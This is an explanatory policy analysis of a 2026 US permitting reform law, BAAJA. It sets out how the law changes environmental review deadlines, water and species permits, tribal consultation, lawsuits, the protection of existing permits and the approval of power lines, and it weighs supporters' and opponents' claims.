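Penalties of this kind can speed up an official who has been neglecting a project, but they do less for an office with too few biologists. *Build a Better BAAJA* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) argued that Congress has to authorize and then provide enough money to restore the agencies' capacity. The law does create a Permitting Improvement Fund of $20 million a year and a public tracker for impact statements and delayed assessments, according to *BAAJA and Tribal Sovereignty After Enactment* (Johansson, 2026), but $20 million is not much for the whole government. An understaffed agency can also meet a deadline by writing a less thorough study. Under BAAJA, a court can send that study back for repair but cannot cancel the approval because of it.

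Faster reviews also have a political effect. Bookbinder noted that a long review gives environmental groups time to organize and inform the public. Developers see that time as pure delay.

### A power line to a data center

Suppose a utility plans a 120-mile transmission line to a group of data centers, and 35 miles of the route cross Bureau of Land Management land. The utility needs a right-of-way, so NEPA applies.

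Under the old procedure, the bureau first checked that the application was complete. This could take months, and no deadline started to run until it was done. The bureau then published a notice of intent, took early comments and wrote a draft impact statement. The council's regulations gave the public at least 45 days to comment on the draft and normally required a 30-day wait between the final version and the decision. Meanwhile, the utility needed a wetland permit, a state water certification, a consultation on endangered species and a review of historic places, each with its own timetable.

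The line would probably still need an impact statement under BAAJA. Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026) compared several of the old and new time limits, which would affect this line as follows:

| Step | Before BAAJA | Under BAAJA |
|---|---|---|
| Level of review | Agencies could reach different decisions | The lead agency's decision binds the others |
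| Impact statement | Two-year limit, with extensions | More deadlines along the way, which the utility can enforce in court |
| Endangered species consultation | Normally up to 135 days, on a separate timetable | Shorter, and tied to the NEPA deadlines |
| State water certification | Up to one year | Nine months for specified gas and transmission projects |
| Time for opponents to sue over the NEPA review | Up to six years | 150 days |

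For a new line that goes through the full process, the decision may come only months sooner, because the two-year limit already existed. The utility could save much more time by avoiding the study. If the state has already reviewed the whole route and its review qualifies as equivalent, the bureau may not need to write its own. If stronger wires on an existing line could carry enough power, the utility could use the exclusion for reconductoring and finish the NEPA step in days or weeks.

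### How much delay does NEPA cause?

The Council on Environmental Quality once estimated that about 95 percent of NEPA decisions were categorical exclusions and less than 1 percent were environmental impact statements, which are what the debate about delay is mostly about.

R Street's 2021 research found that impact statements took 4.5 years on average. A quarter took more than six years, and 9.5 percent took more than ten. Camacho and colleagues cited a median of 2.2 years for 2024, down 28 percent from roughly three years in 2020, so the median had already fallen before BAAJA. The 4.5-year average isn't directly comparable with the 2.2-year median, because a few extremely long reviews can pull an average far above the median.

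The scholars concluded that recent reforms were already working and that further cuts would gain little speed. The first conclusion is well supported, but the second is less certain because a median of 2.2 years means that more than half of the statements finished in 2024 exceeded the two-year limit, though many of them began before Congress set it. Review times also depend heavily on who is in charge. In April 2025, the Interior Department announced emergency procedures meant to finish impact statements for favored energy projects in about 28 days.

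Lawsuits add time after the review ends. Joule Post cited a July 2025 study by Resources for the Future, an economics research group, which found that opponents had sued over nearly a third of the solar projects and half of the wind projects that had completed an impact statement. The challenged projects took 53 months to reach operation, compared with 38 for the others. The lawsuits probably don't account for all of that 15-month difference, because opponents are more likely to sue over large projects in sensitive places, which might have been slow anyway.

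The Breakthrough Institute, which favors faster permitting, studied 387 NEPA cases that federal appeals courts decided between 2013 and 2022. Agencies won 71 percent of the challenges to energy projects, yet litigation delayed those projects by 3.9 years on average, according to Joule Post. Cases that reach an appeals court are the ones both sides fought the longest, so 3.9 years is too high for a typical lawsuit. Supporters of BAAJA can point to the years projects lost to lawsuits that mostly failed, while opponents can answer that agencies lost more than a quarter of those challenges.

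None of these figures shows how much sooner a project would have opened without NEPA, because a shorter review helps only if NEPA is the last thing the project is waiting for. SunZia, a 550-mile power line from New Mexico to Arizona, applied for its federal right-of-way in 2008 and began construction in 2023. Federal review took up many of those years, but the military also objected to the route near a missile range, and New Mexico regulators rejected an application in 2018. Wind and solar projects also wait for grid connections. Joule Post reported that Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory put the median time from connection request to operation at about 4.5 years.

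### Clean Water Act

Section 401 of the Clean Water Act lets states block federal permits for projects that might discharge anything into protected waters. The federal agency cannot approve such a project until the state certifies that the project will meet water quality standards. New York refused certification for the Constitution gas pipeline in 2016, and Washington State refused it for a coal export terminal in 2017.

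BAAJA makes it much harder for a state to refuse a certificate. The state will have to show by "clear and convincing evidence" that no change to the project and no reasonable condition would let it meet the standards. Normally, whoever challenges a government decision has to prove it wrong, and the agency needs only reasonable support in its record. Bookbinder pointed out that BAAJA reverses this only when a state refuses. If a state grants a certificate and a downstream town objects, the town still has to prove the decision wrong.

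Accounts differ on what role states still have in reviewing pipelines and power lines. Bookbinder wrote that the November 7 version exempted both from section 401, apart from minor discharges at pipeline compressor stations. Joule Post reported after the signing that states have nine months to decide on specified gas and transmission projects, a deadline that would make no sense if those projects were fully exempt. Most likely, states still issue certificates for them but can consider fewer effects. Johansson described the enacted law similarly and added that supporters credited the negotiations with restoring some state authority.

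For the 120-mile power line, the state might still regulate a discharge at a construction site but have less power over how the whole route affects its streams. Camacho and colleagues said the changes would hobble state and tribal authority over water. Supporters wanted to solve a real problem, since a single state could block an interstate project that federal regulators had approved. But the new standard also protects projects that a state opposes only because of their effects on water.

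The law also changes section 404, which covers filling wetlands and streams. Many projects do not need an individual permit because the Army Corps has issued nationwide permits for common types of work, with standard conditions. A power line can usually cross a wetland under a nationwide permit if it destroys no more than half an acre at each crossing. BAAJA extends the life of these permits from five years to ten, narrows the effects that the Corps must consider when it writes them, and puts several into law, including the one for oil and gas pipelines.

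The Institute for Progress argued that developers need more certainty about nationwide permits. Developers were alarmed in 2020 when a federal judge in Montana canceled the nationwide permit for pipelines and other utility lines because the Corps had not consulted on endangered species. The scholars worried about the wetlands, especially those that protect low-income communities on the Gulf Coast from storm surge. A nationwide permit works well for small crossings, but a pipeline can use the same permit hundreds of times along its route, causing much more damage in total than at any one crossing.

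Section 402 permits, which cover pollution from pipes and other fixed sources, will also last ten years instead of five. Bookbinder expected this to slow cleanup in states that regularly tighten their permits. He expected little effect elsewhere, because many states already let old permits continue indefinitely while a renewal is pending.

The Environmental Protection Agency issued its own water rule on December 2, the day before Trump signed BAAJA. The statute overrides the rule where they conflict. A future administration could rewrite the rule, but only Congress could lower the burden of proof that BAAJA puts on the states.

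### Endangered Species Act

Section 7 of the act bars federal agencies from approving projects that are likely to jeopardize a protected species. Agencies must consult the Fish and Wildlife Service or, for most marine species, the National Marine Fisheries Service. Experts at either service can propose changes to a project.

BAAJA lets the Interior Department hand the consultation work to a state. According to Bookbinder, Interior can do so based on the state's "current or future" ability to do the work, so a state might take over before it has the staff. He called this an effective repeal of the act in any state that does not believe in protecting species.

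That overstates what the text says, because the ban on jeopardizing a species remains. But the ban has little effect if the people who decide what counts as jeopardy want the project to go ahead. California and Texas, for example, have taken over federal NEPA reviews for many highway projects, and they usually have reason to finish them quickly. A state that hopes to attract data centers would have a similar incentive in a consultation over their power lines.

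The Institute for Progress gave a simpler reason for the change: consultations take too long. It also supported the bill's definition of the "best available" scientific evidence that the services must use. State biologists may know local species better than a distant federal office does. How well the change works depends largely on whether Interior can take the work back from a state that does it badly, and Johansson found that the remaining federal safeguards were unclear.

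### Historic places and consultation with tribes

Section 106 of the National Historic Preservation Act requires a federal agency to consider how a project would affect historic places before approving it. Such places include burial grounds, ceremonial sites and whole landscapes that matter to a tribe's religion or culture. The agency must consult tribes about them, but a tribe cannot veto the project.

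The SunZia transmission line shows why the early steps matter. The Tohono O'odham Nation and the San Carlos Apache Tribe argued that the Interior Department had approved the route through Arizona's San Pedro Valley without properly consulting them about the valley's cultural importance. They sued in January 2024, after construction had begun. An appeals court allowed the case to go ahead in May 2025, when much of the line was already built.

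The introduced version of BAAJA alarmed tribes because it changed nearly every step of section 106. In *BAAJA's Empty Promises to Tribal Nations*, Barrington (2026) compared the bill's text with its supporters' claims. She found that under the bill an agency "may consult" tribes, but does not have to, when it identifies the places at stake. Federal officials would decide which places counted as sacred and whether a project harmed them, and tribes would get less time to respond. The Interior Department could take over a tribal preservation office that fell behind. The bill offered money for those offices but did not guarantee it.

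Supporters said the same bill would benefit tribes. Barrington quoted the Searchlight Institute, a think tank, which said tribes would have "a seat from the start of consultation through every major decision." The Institute for Progress argued that tribes needed BAAJA because the Advisory Council on Historic Preservation, the federal agency that writes the section 106 rules, had drafted a rule that would weaken consultation, and a statute would limit how much the agency could weaken it.

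Eleven tribal organizations responded to this after the November 7 rewrite. They said that much of BAAJA's language would write parts of the draft rule into law, according to *Tribal Organizations Urge Congress to Halt BAAJA Over Threats to Tribal Sovereignty* (2026) from the National Congress of American Indians (NCAI), the oldest and largest organization of tribal governments. If they are right, BAAJA makes permanent some of what a later administration could have undone.

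Bookbinder, who opposed the bill, wrote that in the rewrite its sponsors had backed away from most of the procedural changes that disadvantaged state and tribal preservation offices. But an agency could still override those offices if it found that "other considerations outweigh the consideration of historic preservation." The bill did not define those considerations, and courts generally could not review the decision.

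Johansson described similar problems in the enacted law. It narrows which federal actions need a historic-preservation review and what counts as harm, and it gives agencies more discretion over when to consult. If an agency leaves a sacred site out of the area it plans to study, later consultation may never cover that site. Johansson also noted that some supporters said the revisions strengthened the consultation requirements. Both descriptions can be true, since a law can require more of an agency once consultation begins and still let the agency decide that consultation is unnecessary.

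Tribes gain some control over projects on their own land. Any federally recognized tribe with approved leasing regulations can lease its trust land, and the law removes limits on how long those leases can last. A tribe whose environmental procedures meet the law's criteria can also authorize certain activities without the interior secretary's approval for each one. When a tribe proposes a project, agencies must presume that doing nothing would harm the tribe. All three changes could help a tribe that wants to build a solar farm or lease land for a data center.

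These powers do not help tribes protect the many sacred places that lie outside their reservations. The 120-mile power line could cross a burial ground without touching tribal land. Tribal organizations argued that early consultation can save a developer time in such a case, because only the tribe may know that the site is there, and a route is easiest to move while it is still being planned.

Tribes also objected to how Congress had treated them. The scholars noted that the 575 federally recognized tribes had about two days to read the 494-page rewrite before the first Senate vote. The Coalition for Tribal Sovereignty's *BAAJA & Section 106 Resources* (2026) lists letters and statements dated November 9 and 10 from the Fort Peck Tribes, the Coeur d'Alene Tribe, the Kaibab Band of Paiute Indians, the Crow Creek Sioux Tribe and the Northern Arapaho Business Council. NCAI and the other organizations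 had asked Congress to postpone the bill until the next session.

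## How does the law limit lawsuits and protect permits?

A developer can lose a federal permit if opponents persuade a court to cancel it or if the government revokes it. BAAJA reduces both risks. Section 1110 limits lawsuits over environmental reviews, and the Project Certainty title limits what agencies can do to a permit after granting it. These protections apply to pipelines as well as wind farms, so both parties could support them but also had reasons to worry about them.

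### How people challenged a permit before

NEPA had no lawsuit rules of its own, so opponents of a project sued under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which lets anyone "adversely affected or aggrieved" by a federal agency's decision ask a court to review it. According to Bookbinder, they could sue over any issue that anyone had raised in comments to the agency. The Constitution also requires plaintiffs to have an actual or imminent injury that a court could remedy. An environmental group usually met this requirement by finding a member the project would affect, such as someone who fished in a river that a pipeline would cross.

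Press accounts differ on how long opponents had. Inquisitr's *Trump permitting law cuts window to sue over energy projects* (2026) gave the old limit as five years, crediting the news agency UPI, and Jeffries used the same number. The main statutes have no five-year limit for these suits. They set different deadlines for different projects:

- Six years was the general rule for suing a federal agency. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that the clock starts when the decision injures the person suing, which can be long after the agency made it.
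- Two years applied to "covered projects" under FAST-41, a 2015 law that coordinates federal permits for large projects, typically those costing more than $200 million. The U.S. Code's *Litigation, judicial review, and savings provision* counts the two years from the official notice of the agency's final decision. Several big offshore wind farms were covered projects, and data centers can be too.
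- For highways and public transit, the limit was already 150 days.
- Opponents of an interstate gas pipeline had to ask FERC to reconsider its approval first, and then had 60 days to go to court after FERC ruled on that request.

The new 150-day limit cuts the time to sue by about 93 percent for projects previously under the general rule and by about 80 percent for FAST-41 projects. It does not shorten the time for pipeline opponents.

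If the opponents won, the judge usually canceled the permit, a remedy called vacatur, but could instead send the decision back to the agency for repair and leave the permit in force. In choosing, judges considered how serious the agency's mistake was and how much disruption canceling the permit would cause. They could also issue a preliminary injunction to halt construction while the case was pending if the opponents were likely to win and would otherwise suffer irreversible harm.

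Opponents who won in court did not always stop a project. In 2020 a federal judge found that the Army Corps of Engineers should have prepared an environmental impact statement for the Dakota Access oil pipeline's crossing under a reservoir near the Standing Rock Sioux Reservation. He canceled the permission for the crossing and ordered the company to empty the pipeline. An appeals court upheld the cancellation but reversed the order to shut down, and oil kept flowing. Even Bookbinder acknowledged that courts had become "far more reluctant" to cancel permits over NEPA mistakes, because the agency usually reaches the same decision again.

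### Who can sue now

Bookbinder did not consider the 150-day limit the main problem, writing that people who have followed a NEPA review have plenty of time to decide whether to sue and that plaintiffs try to file quickly anyway. Section 1110, as introduced, also sent NEPA cases directly to the federal appeals court for the project's region. Opponents can start a case there with a one-page petition and then have months to file their full arguments.

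Going straight to an appeals court removes a stage of litigation, which could save a developer a year or more. But Law360's *Permit Bill Speeds Up Project Fights With Appeals Court Push* reports that lawyers cautioned it might not produce faster results. Appeals courts have backlogs, and they are not set up to gather evidence when the sides disagree about what an agency knew.

The limits on who may sue could matter more than the deadline. Only people who took part in the formal comment process can sue, and under the introduced text they can raise only issues from their own comments. FAST-41 already required plaintiffs to have commented, but they could sue over an issue that "any commenter" had raised, according to the U.S. Code. FAST-41 also made an exception where the agency had given the public no reasonable opportunity to comment on that issue.

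Under the introduced version of BAAJA, a group could not sue over an issue that only someone else had raised in comments. For example, a fishing club might comment on how a new power line would affect a trout stream, while a farmer comments on drainage. If the agency's answer to the farmer was badly wrong and he couldn't afford a lawyer, the club could take up his point in court under the old rules but not under this version. Bookbinder said similar rules for gas and power projects had been an "enormously problematic 'gotcha.'" The restriction does little to prevent surprises, since the agency has already seen the farmer's comment, and it favors groups that can afford to have a lawyer write long comments on everything. Categorical exclusions usually have no comment period, so courts may have to decide who can challenge one.

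The introduced text also required an injury "amounting to direct harm." Bookbinder objected that the bill did not define the phrase. A family whose well runs dry beside a construction site would presumably qualify. It is less clear whether someone worried about a pipeline's effect on the climate would, or even someone who hikes in a valley that a power line will cross. Environmental groups have relied on injuries like the hiker's since the 1970s.

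### What a court can order now

Under BAAJA, a court that finds an environmental review inadequate can only send the review back to the agency, and the permit "shall remain in effect" in the meantime. Bookbinder confirmed that the November 7 rewrite kept this rule. The introduced version also barred preliminary injunctions over NEPA violations. Courts could still issue them under other laws, such as the Endangered Species Act, but only if opponents showed a "substantial likelihood" of winning rather than just a likelihood.

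A Nevada case shows the difference this could make. The Bureau of Land Management approved the first data center on federal land using an environmental review written for a solar power plant. An appeals board inside the Interior Department put the approval on hold because it found that environmental groups were likely to prove a NEPA violation, according to Law360's *Interior Board Stays BLM Data Center Approval In Nevada*. If a court found the same violation under BAAJA, it would have to leave the approval in force while the bureau wrote a better review, and the developer could build in the meantime.

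Opponents expect agencies to take advantage of this. Bookbinder imagined a two-page impact statement finding no significant effects from a coal plant in a poor neighborhood, and argued that hardly anyone would bother to sue over it. Sankar (2026) made the same argument for Earthjustice, especially about agencies that act in bad faith, in *The permitting bill will let the Trump administration ignore NEPA*. An agency still has to write the document, and officials often want a respectable one, but the rule is weak because it relies on their goodwill.

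The best reply comes from C2ES Action (2026), a climate advocacy group that supported the bill and hired the law firm Arnold & Porter to examine the Senate-passed text. The lawyers concluded that, with some exceptions, the bill did not significantly change what courts could order under permitting statutes other than NEPA. For example, a court could still cancel a permit that violated the Clean Air Act. The lawyers also expected NEPA studies to remain useful, because agencies need a good record to defend permits under those other laws.

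This is a fair point about the statutes that limit pollution or protect species. It applies less where NEPA is the only law that requires anyone to study a problem, such as the noise from a row of gas turbines. The Clean Water Act is also a partial exception. Bookbinder wrote that when a court reviews a wetlands permit for compliance with that act, it can order the Army Corps to fix a defect only if there is an "imminent and substantial danger" to health or the environment. A permit that wrongly let a company fill 40 acres of marsh might not meet that test.

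People can still sue under NEPA, but a lawsuit can no longer stop the project that prompted it. The House Democratic leaders' claim that the bill "eliminates judicial review" therefore exaggerates, though for NEPA cases it does so less than it seems to. Renewable developers benefit too, because their opponents also rely on NEPA and have taken many wind and solar projects to court.

### Taking back a permit

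The main provision of the Project Certainty title, section 1401, prohibits a federal department or agency from taking new action to revoke, suspend, reopen or materially change a permit. It also bars some other actions that would interfere with building a project or running it "at normal capacity." These protections apply only if the project has a nonfederal sponsor, such as a company or a state, and the permit was in effect on or after November 6, 2026.

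The protection applies regardless of energy type. It covers a gas pipeline, and probably also a data center that needed an Army Corps permit for its access road. This will make it hard for the next president to withdraw permits that the Trump administration grants for drilling or for data centers on public land.

An earlier ban on revoking permits was much weaker. Golden (2025), in *Amendment to the Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute*, added it to the SPEED Act, but it applied "except as provided in this subsection or existing law." The amendment also included a disclaimer that it was not intended to limit an agency's existing authority over permits. Agencies usually revoke permits under existing authority, so the ban left them most of the power that worried developers. Legal Planet (2025), an environmental law blog, pointed out that the SPEED Act also left an agency that wants to stop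 a project free to cooperate with opponents who have sued over it. A bipartisan group in the House had meanwhile proposed the FREEDOM Act, which Institute for Progress' *How to Create Real Permitting Certainty* recommended because, as BAAJA now does, it combined a ban on revoking permits with deadlines for issuing them and remedies in court.

The ban's effectiveness will depend on the exceptions in section 1401. One covers court orders. Another covers any action "taken pursuant to any applicable law or regulation," which the two sides interpret very differently.

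Bookbinder argued that section 1401 shields projects with federal permits from later changes in federal law. An agency that tried to enforce such a change would have to prove that an exception applied, and could face billions of dollars in penalties if it failed. Gumm reported that scholars called these "forever permits." California Attorney General's *Caution, Work in Progress* (2026) announced a letter in which a coalition of Democratic state attorneys general asked for more revisions. They worried about locking later administrations into unlawful permits that nobody had challenged in court.

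Arnold & Porter's lawyers thought the exception for applicable laws resolved most of this. On their reading, an agency can still adopt a new pollution rule for all power plants and enforce it against a plant that already has its permits. Inspections and fines would usually be allowed too, since they do not change the permit or stop the project. The lawyers were less sure about a court order to install new pollution equipment, which they said "arguably" does not interfere with a project that must comply with the law anyway.

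The exception also helps an administration that dislikes a project. When the Interior Department stopped work on offshore wind farms, it cited its powers under the federal offshore leasing law and related regulations. If "any applicable law or regulation" includes those powers, section 1401 has the same loophole as the SPEED Act. If it covers only general rules that apply to every project of a kind, as Arnold & Porter's explanation suggests, wind developers get real protection. The second reading makes more sense, because Congress is unlikely to have written a long ban and then exempted everything it banned. But the words "generally applicable" come from the Arnold & Porter memo and do not appear in the phrase it quotes from the bill.

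Heatmap's *Why Project Certainty Is the Thorniest Part of the Permitting Bill* (2026) raised the problem of unintended consequences a week before the rewrite. It is hard to write an exception that lets a future president tighten mercury limits without letting the current one stop a wind farm, since both would say they were applying the law.

### Refusing or ignoring an application

Two more sections of the title cover developers who never get a permit and so gain nothing from the ban on taking permits back. Section 1403 deals with unreasonable delay. Federal law already let a developer ask a court to order a decision that an agency had "unreasonably delayed," but judges usually gave agencies a lot of time because most statutes set no deadline. BAAJA's fixed deadlines should make these cases easier to win. The legal scholars objected that a developer could go to court to "force fast approvals,"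 while people living near a project could not get it paused over a faulty review.

Courts normally order an agency to decide on a permit rather than granting it themselves, so the agency can still say no. It has to give reasons, and the developer can challenge them, but by then another year may have passed.

Section 1402 is meant to make it expensive for the government to keep refusing permits for one type of project. If denials for that type rise substantially, a developer could collect between 50 and 100 percent of its construction costs from the government, according to the scholars' description of the Senate-passed bill. The developer of a $5 billion wind farm could collect at least $2.5 billion. The scholars called this a taxpayer-funded windfall, and they have a point, because the officials who refuse the permits won't pay for it. But Congress has few other ways to discourage an administration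 from rejecting all solar farms by giving a slightly different reason for each.

The provision is also limited in practice because developers have to show a pattern of denials, which takes time to build up. If an agency never answers applications, there are no denials to show, and developers have to rely on the deadlines instead.

### The test case: wind and solar since 2025

The Trump administration has used nearly every method these sections are meant to prevent. On his first day in office, Trump ordered agencies to stop issuing new approvals for wind projects. A federal judge struck down the freeze in December 2025, and an appeals court later dismissed the government's challenge, according to Windtech International's *US appeals court dismisses US administration challenge over wind permitting freeze*.

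In April 2025 the Interior Department halted construction of Empire Wind, a wind farm off New York that had all its permits. Its developer, Equinor, said the stoppage was costing about $50 million a week. The department let work resume a month later. Mondaq's *When Is a Final Approval Not the Final Word* warned that companies and their lenders could no longer assume that a fully permitted project was safe during construction.

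Revolution Wind, off Rhode Island, has had the most interruptions. The department stopped it in August 2025, when it was about 80 percent complete, and a judge let work resume a month later. That December, the department suspended the five projects, including Revolution Wind, citing national security. Revolution Wind had 58 of its 65 turbines in place by then. By early February 2026, judges had allowed construction to resume at all five, and Law360's *Feds' Wind Farm National Security Claim Faces Skepticism* reported that some of them suggested the government was not making the claim in good faith.

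For projects on land, delays have mattered more than cancellations. In July 2025 the Interior Department began requiring the secretary's office to review decisions on wind and solar projects, including many routine ones. That October it canceled a combined environmental review for seven solar farms in Nevada that could have produced about 6.2 gigawatts, more than six times the estimated power of Colossus 2's computing equipment. It also withdrew the Biden administration's approval of Lava Ridge, a large wind farm in Idaho.

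The main protections would have applied to these actions unevenly:

| Government action | What BAAJA offers a developer in the same position |
|---|---|
| Freeze on new wind approvals | No permit to protect, but deadlines that a court can enforce |
| Stop-work orders at Empire and Revolution | Section 1401 appears to prohibit them, unless an exception applies |
| Cancellation of Lava Ridge's approval | Same, but only for permits in effect on or after November 6, 2026 |
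| Extra reviews of solar decisions | Deadlines, and possibly a claim for unreasonable delay |
| Canceled review for the Nevada solar farms | Little until each developer files its own application |

Besides Lava Ridge, Heatmap's *What a President Can and Can't Do Under the Senate Permitting Bill* (2026) discusses Keystone XL, the oil pipeline from Canada whose permit President Joe Biden revoked on his first day in office. Republicans often cite that revocation as the reason for a law like this one, but the ban may not cover it. Section 1401 restricts a "department or agency," and the Supreme Court has held that the president is not an agency under the Administrative Procedure Act. Biden himself revoked Keystone's border-crossing permit, which Trump had issued personally.

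### Asking a judge to send the permit back

After losing in court over its stop-work orders, the administration relied more on voluntary remand, which means asking a judge to return an approval to the agency for reconsideration. Local opponents had sued to overturn the approvals of several offshore wind farms. Government lawyers would normally defend those approvals, but they asked the judges to send them back to the Interior Department. Canary Media's *Trump admin finds yet another way to attack offshore wind* reported that the targets included operating wind farms as well as proposed ones.

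The government had made at least five of these requests by December 2026, according to Heatmap's *Did Trump Just Sign Away His War on Offshore Wind?* (2026). Judges granted them for SouthCoast Wind, off Massachusetts, and Atlantic Shores, off New Jersey. *Trump admin to reconsider permits for Atlantic Shores wind project* (Zhang, 2026) described the August ruling on Atlantic Shores as the industry's latest setback. Requests for Revolution Wind and other New England projects were still pending when Trump signed BAAJA.

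A permit can lose much of its value before anyone formally cancels it. US Wind, which plans a wind farm off Maryland, told a court in late 2025 that it was not waiting for any federal approval. It had still put off detailed engineering because the work was expensive and the government might revoke the permit.

The Revolution Wind request came while the Senate was considering the bill. Law360's *Trump Admin Tests Permit Bill In Seeking Offshore Wind Redo* reported that Whitehouse, who represents Rhode Island, had warned that more moves against wind and solar could derail the deal. The November 7 version of section 1401 lists "remand" and "reopen" among the actions it prohibits, and those words fit what the government has been asking judges to do.

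The government can answer that section 1401 does not apply to court orders, and a remand is a court order. A wind developer would reply that the agency broke the law by asking for the remand. The developer could also cite section 1110, which keeps a permit in force while an agency repairs its environmental review. But that would help only with NEPA claims, and most of these suits also rely on other laws. It is also unclear how far the new rules apply to suits that opponents filed before December 3. Heatmap concluded only that the law "may" weaken the campaign against offshore wind, which seems right.

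### Does the law bind the administration?

Whitehouse has said his goal for BAAJA was more renewable energy. Trump "has not been keen to support" it, according to *Trump signs permitting bill into law* (Portuondo, 2026). The bill's Democratic sponsors argued that its protections would free projects the administration had held up. House Democratic leaders replied that the bill "fails to guarantee in law" that the administration will follow through on low-carbon projects.

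The sponsors have the better argument about projects that already have permits. An agency must now find an exception and defend it in court to stop one, and it may owe a lot of money if it loses. Before BAAJA, a developer had to show that the agency had acted unreasonably or exceeded its powers under another statute. Wind developers won most of those cases, but a specific prohibition should help them win sooner and reassure lenders.

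The House leaders are right about projects still waiting for a permit. Nothing in the sections on lawsuits or project certainty requires the Interior Department to approve any wind or solar farm. The department must answer by the deadlines, and the compensation rule penalizes a pattern of refusals, but an official can still refuse a permit by writing a plausible explanation. A true guarantee of approval would be difficult to draft, since some applications should be rejected.

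The administration's statements do little to clarify how it will treat renewables. Energy Secretary Wright said the law "will make it easier to build renewables." Jarrod Agen, who runs the White House's energy council, was more careful when reporters asked. He said the government was "going to follow the language that's in the law," which includes the exception for any applicable law or regulation.

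A developer also needs enough money to last until a court rules. At Equinor's estimate of $50 million a week, waiting a month for a ruling would cost more than $200 million, even if the judge then agreed that the agency had broken the law. Large companies can take that risk on a wind farm that is nearly finished, but a smaller solar developer with a doubtful permit may decide to build something else.

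## How does the law change the planning and building of power lines?

Even with a secure permit, a wind farm needs a power line to its customers, as does a gas plant or reactor far from the data centers it supplies. BAAJA's electric transmission title changes how companies plan these lines, get them approved and recover their cost. Gretchen Kershaw of the consultancy Grid Strategies called it "a massive historical change to how transmission is planned, permitted, and paid for" (St. John, 2026, *Transmission lines are the big winner of new permitting reform bill*). The most detailed accounts of the title describe the bill as introduced. The November 7 rewrite kept sections on planning, approval and cost recovery but may have changed their details.

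### Why long lines are hard to build

American companies completed about 1,700 miles of new high-voltage line a year in the early 2010s but only 55 miles in 2023, by Grid Strategies' count. Lines between regions can take 10 to 15 years or longer, according to *Scaling Energy Infrastructure* (2025) by ACORE, a renewable energy trade group.

One reason is that each state along the route must approve the line. A state commission considers whether the line is good for its own residents, who may have to live with the towers while most of the power goes elsewhere. Missouri regulators twice rejected the Grain Belt Express, a line meant to carry Kansas wind power east, before approving it in 2019. In 2021, Maine voters rejected a half-built line that would bring Canadian hydropower to New England, mainly for customers in Massachusetts. A jury later decided the developer had the right to finish it.

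Another obstacle is that regions plan separately. The country has about a dozen planning regions. In some, an independent grid operator plans the lines, while in the Southeast and most of the West the utilities do. Since 2011, FERC has required neighboring regions to share information and consider lines between them, but not to produce a joint plan. A line that looked worthwhile to one region could therefore fail because its neighbor used different forecasts or counted different benefits. Pomerantz and Tait wrote in *Monopoly utilities are likely to try to kill transmission reform* (2026) that "we basically build none" of the interregional lines.

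States and utilities also disagree over who should pay for new lines. Generally, a line's costs are supposed to fall only on the customers who benefit from it. Courts require only that costs roughly match benefits, which leaves room for dispute. The Congressional Research Service's *Electricity Transmission* points out that a dispute over costs can become a dispute over the route, because state regulators are more willing to approve a line if they think its costs are fairly shared.

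### The old backstop power

In 2005, Congress gave FERC the authority to approve some power lines that states had not approved. The industry calls this "backstop" authority because the states get to decide first. The Energy Department first had to study where the grid was congested and designate a "national interest" corridor. FERC could then approve a line in that corridor if a state had "withheld approval" for more than a year, or if the state had no power to approve the line or to consider benefits to other states.

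Two appeals courts made the law largely ineffective. In 2009, one ruled that a state that rejects a line has not "withheld approval," so a state could stop a project by rejecting it promptly. In 2011, another canceled the only two corridors the department had designated because it had not properly consulted the states or studied the environmental effects. FERC could use its power only inside a corridor, so it could no longer use that power anywhere.

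The 2021 infrastructure law let FERC act after a state refused to approve a line. It also allowed corridors for lines that would deliver more "firm or intermittent energy," even where congestion was not the problem, according to E&E News' *Power lines are infrastructure bill’s big climate win*. FERC wrote new rules in 2024, and the Energy Department narrowed its list to three possible corridors that December. But the Congressional Research Service (2026) reported in April that the process was still not final. FERC had not approved any lines this way in more than twenty years.

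### What FERC can approve now

BAAJA seems to remove the corridor requirement. According to Lala, the introduced bill set criteria under which developers could seek a federal permit. The Energy Department would still study congestion, but would designate areas for public financing. If the enacted law works the same way, developers no longer have to wait years for the department to put their routes in a corridor.

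Accounts differ on when FERC can step in. St. John wrote that developers can go to FERC if a year has passed and a state has neither approved nor denied the line. Pomerantz and Tait wrote that FERC could also act after a state rejected the line. The second account is more likely to be right, because FERC already had that power inside corridors, and a law meant to strengthen FERC's backstop authority would be unlikely to take it away.

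| | 2005 law | After the 2021 changes | BAAJA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the line be in a federal corridor? | Yes | Yes, but more places qualify | Apparently not |
| Can FERC act if a state takes more than a year? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can FERC act if a state refuses? | No, after the 2009 ruling | Yes | Probably |

In either case, FERC has to find that the line benefits the public. The test is broad, and FERC will have to decide how much weight to give a state's reasons for refusing. A 2026 U.S. Senate discussion draft, which did not become law, included a more specific test of whether a line meaningfully addressed problems that a national reliability study had found.

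BAAJA still gives power lines less federal help than gas pipelines get, because power line developers have to start with the states. Whitehouse earlier sponsored the SITE Act, which would have created a new federal authority over interstate lines, according to a list of bills from ACEG (2026), a coalition that campaigns for more transmission. BAAJA comes closer to strengthening the federal government's backup authority than to putting it fully in charge.

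### Taking private land

A developer usually needs an easement, the right to build and maintain a line on someone else's land. A farmer can often keep planting under the wires but has to work around the towers. Most owners negotiate a price. If an owner refuses, the developer may be able to use eminent domain, the power to take land for a public purpose in return for fair payment.

States already grant eminent domain to the developers of many lines they approve, so the power is not new with BAAJA. Unlike a state's approval, a FERC permit can grant it in a state that never agreed to the line. Under the backstop law, the developer must try to buy the land before going to court, where the dispute is mostly about price. Since 2021, FERC has also had to find that the developer made a good-faith effort to engage with landowners early.

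The backstop law did not let power line developers take state-owned land, although pipeline companies can, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 2021. If BAAJA kept that exclusion, a state that loses at FERC could still refuse an easement across a state park or wildlife area and force the developer to find another route.

### Planning across regions

According to Pomerantz and Tait, neighboring regions will have to plan lines together and agree on planning methods. This should keep two regions that study the same line from getting incompatible answers.

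Within each region, the law builds on FERC's Order 1920. That 2024 rule requires grid operators and utilities to plan at least 20 years ahead and test their plans against several possible futures, such as faster growth in electricity demand. *BAAJA Electric Sector Modeling* (2026), from the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group that opposed the bill, says BAAJA writes the order into statute. That would make the requirements harder to challenge in court, as states and utilities had done, and harder for a later commission to weaken.

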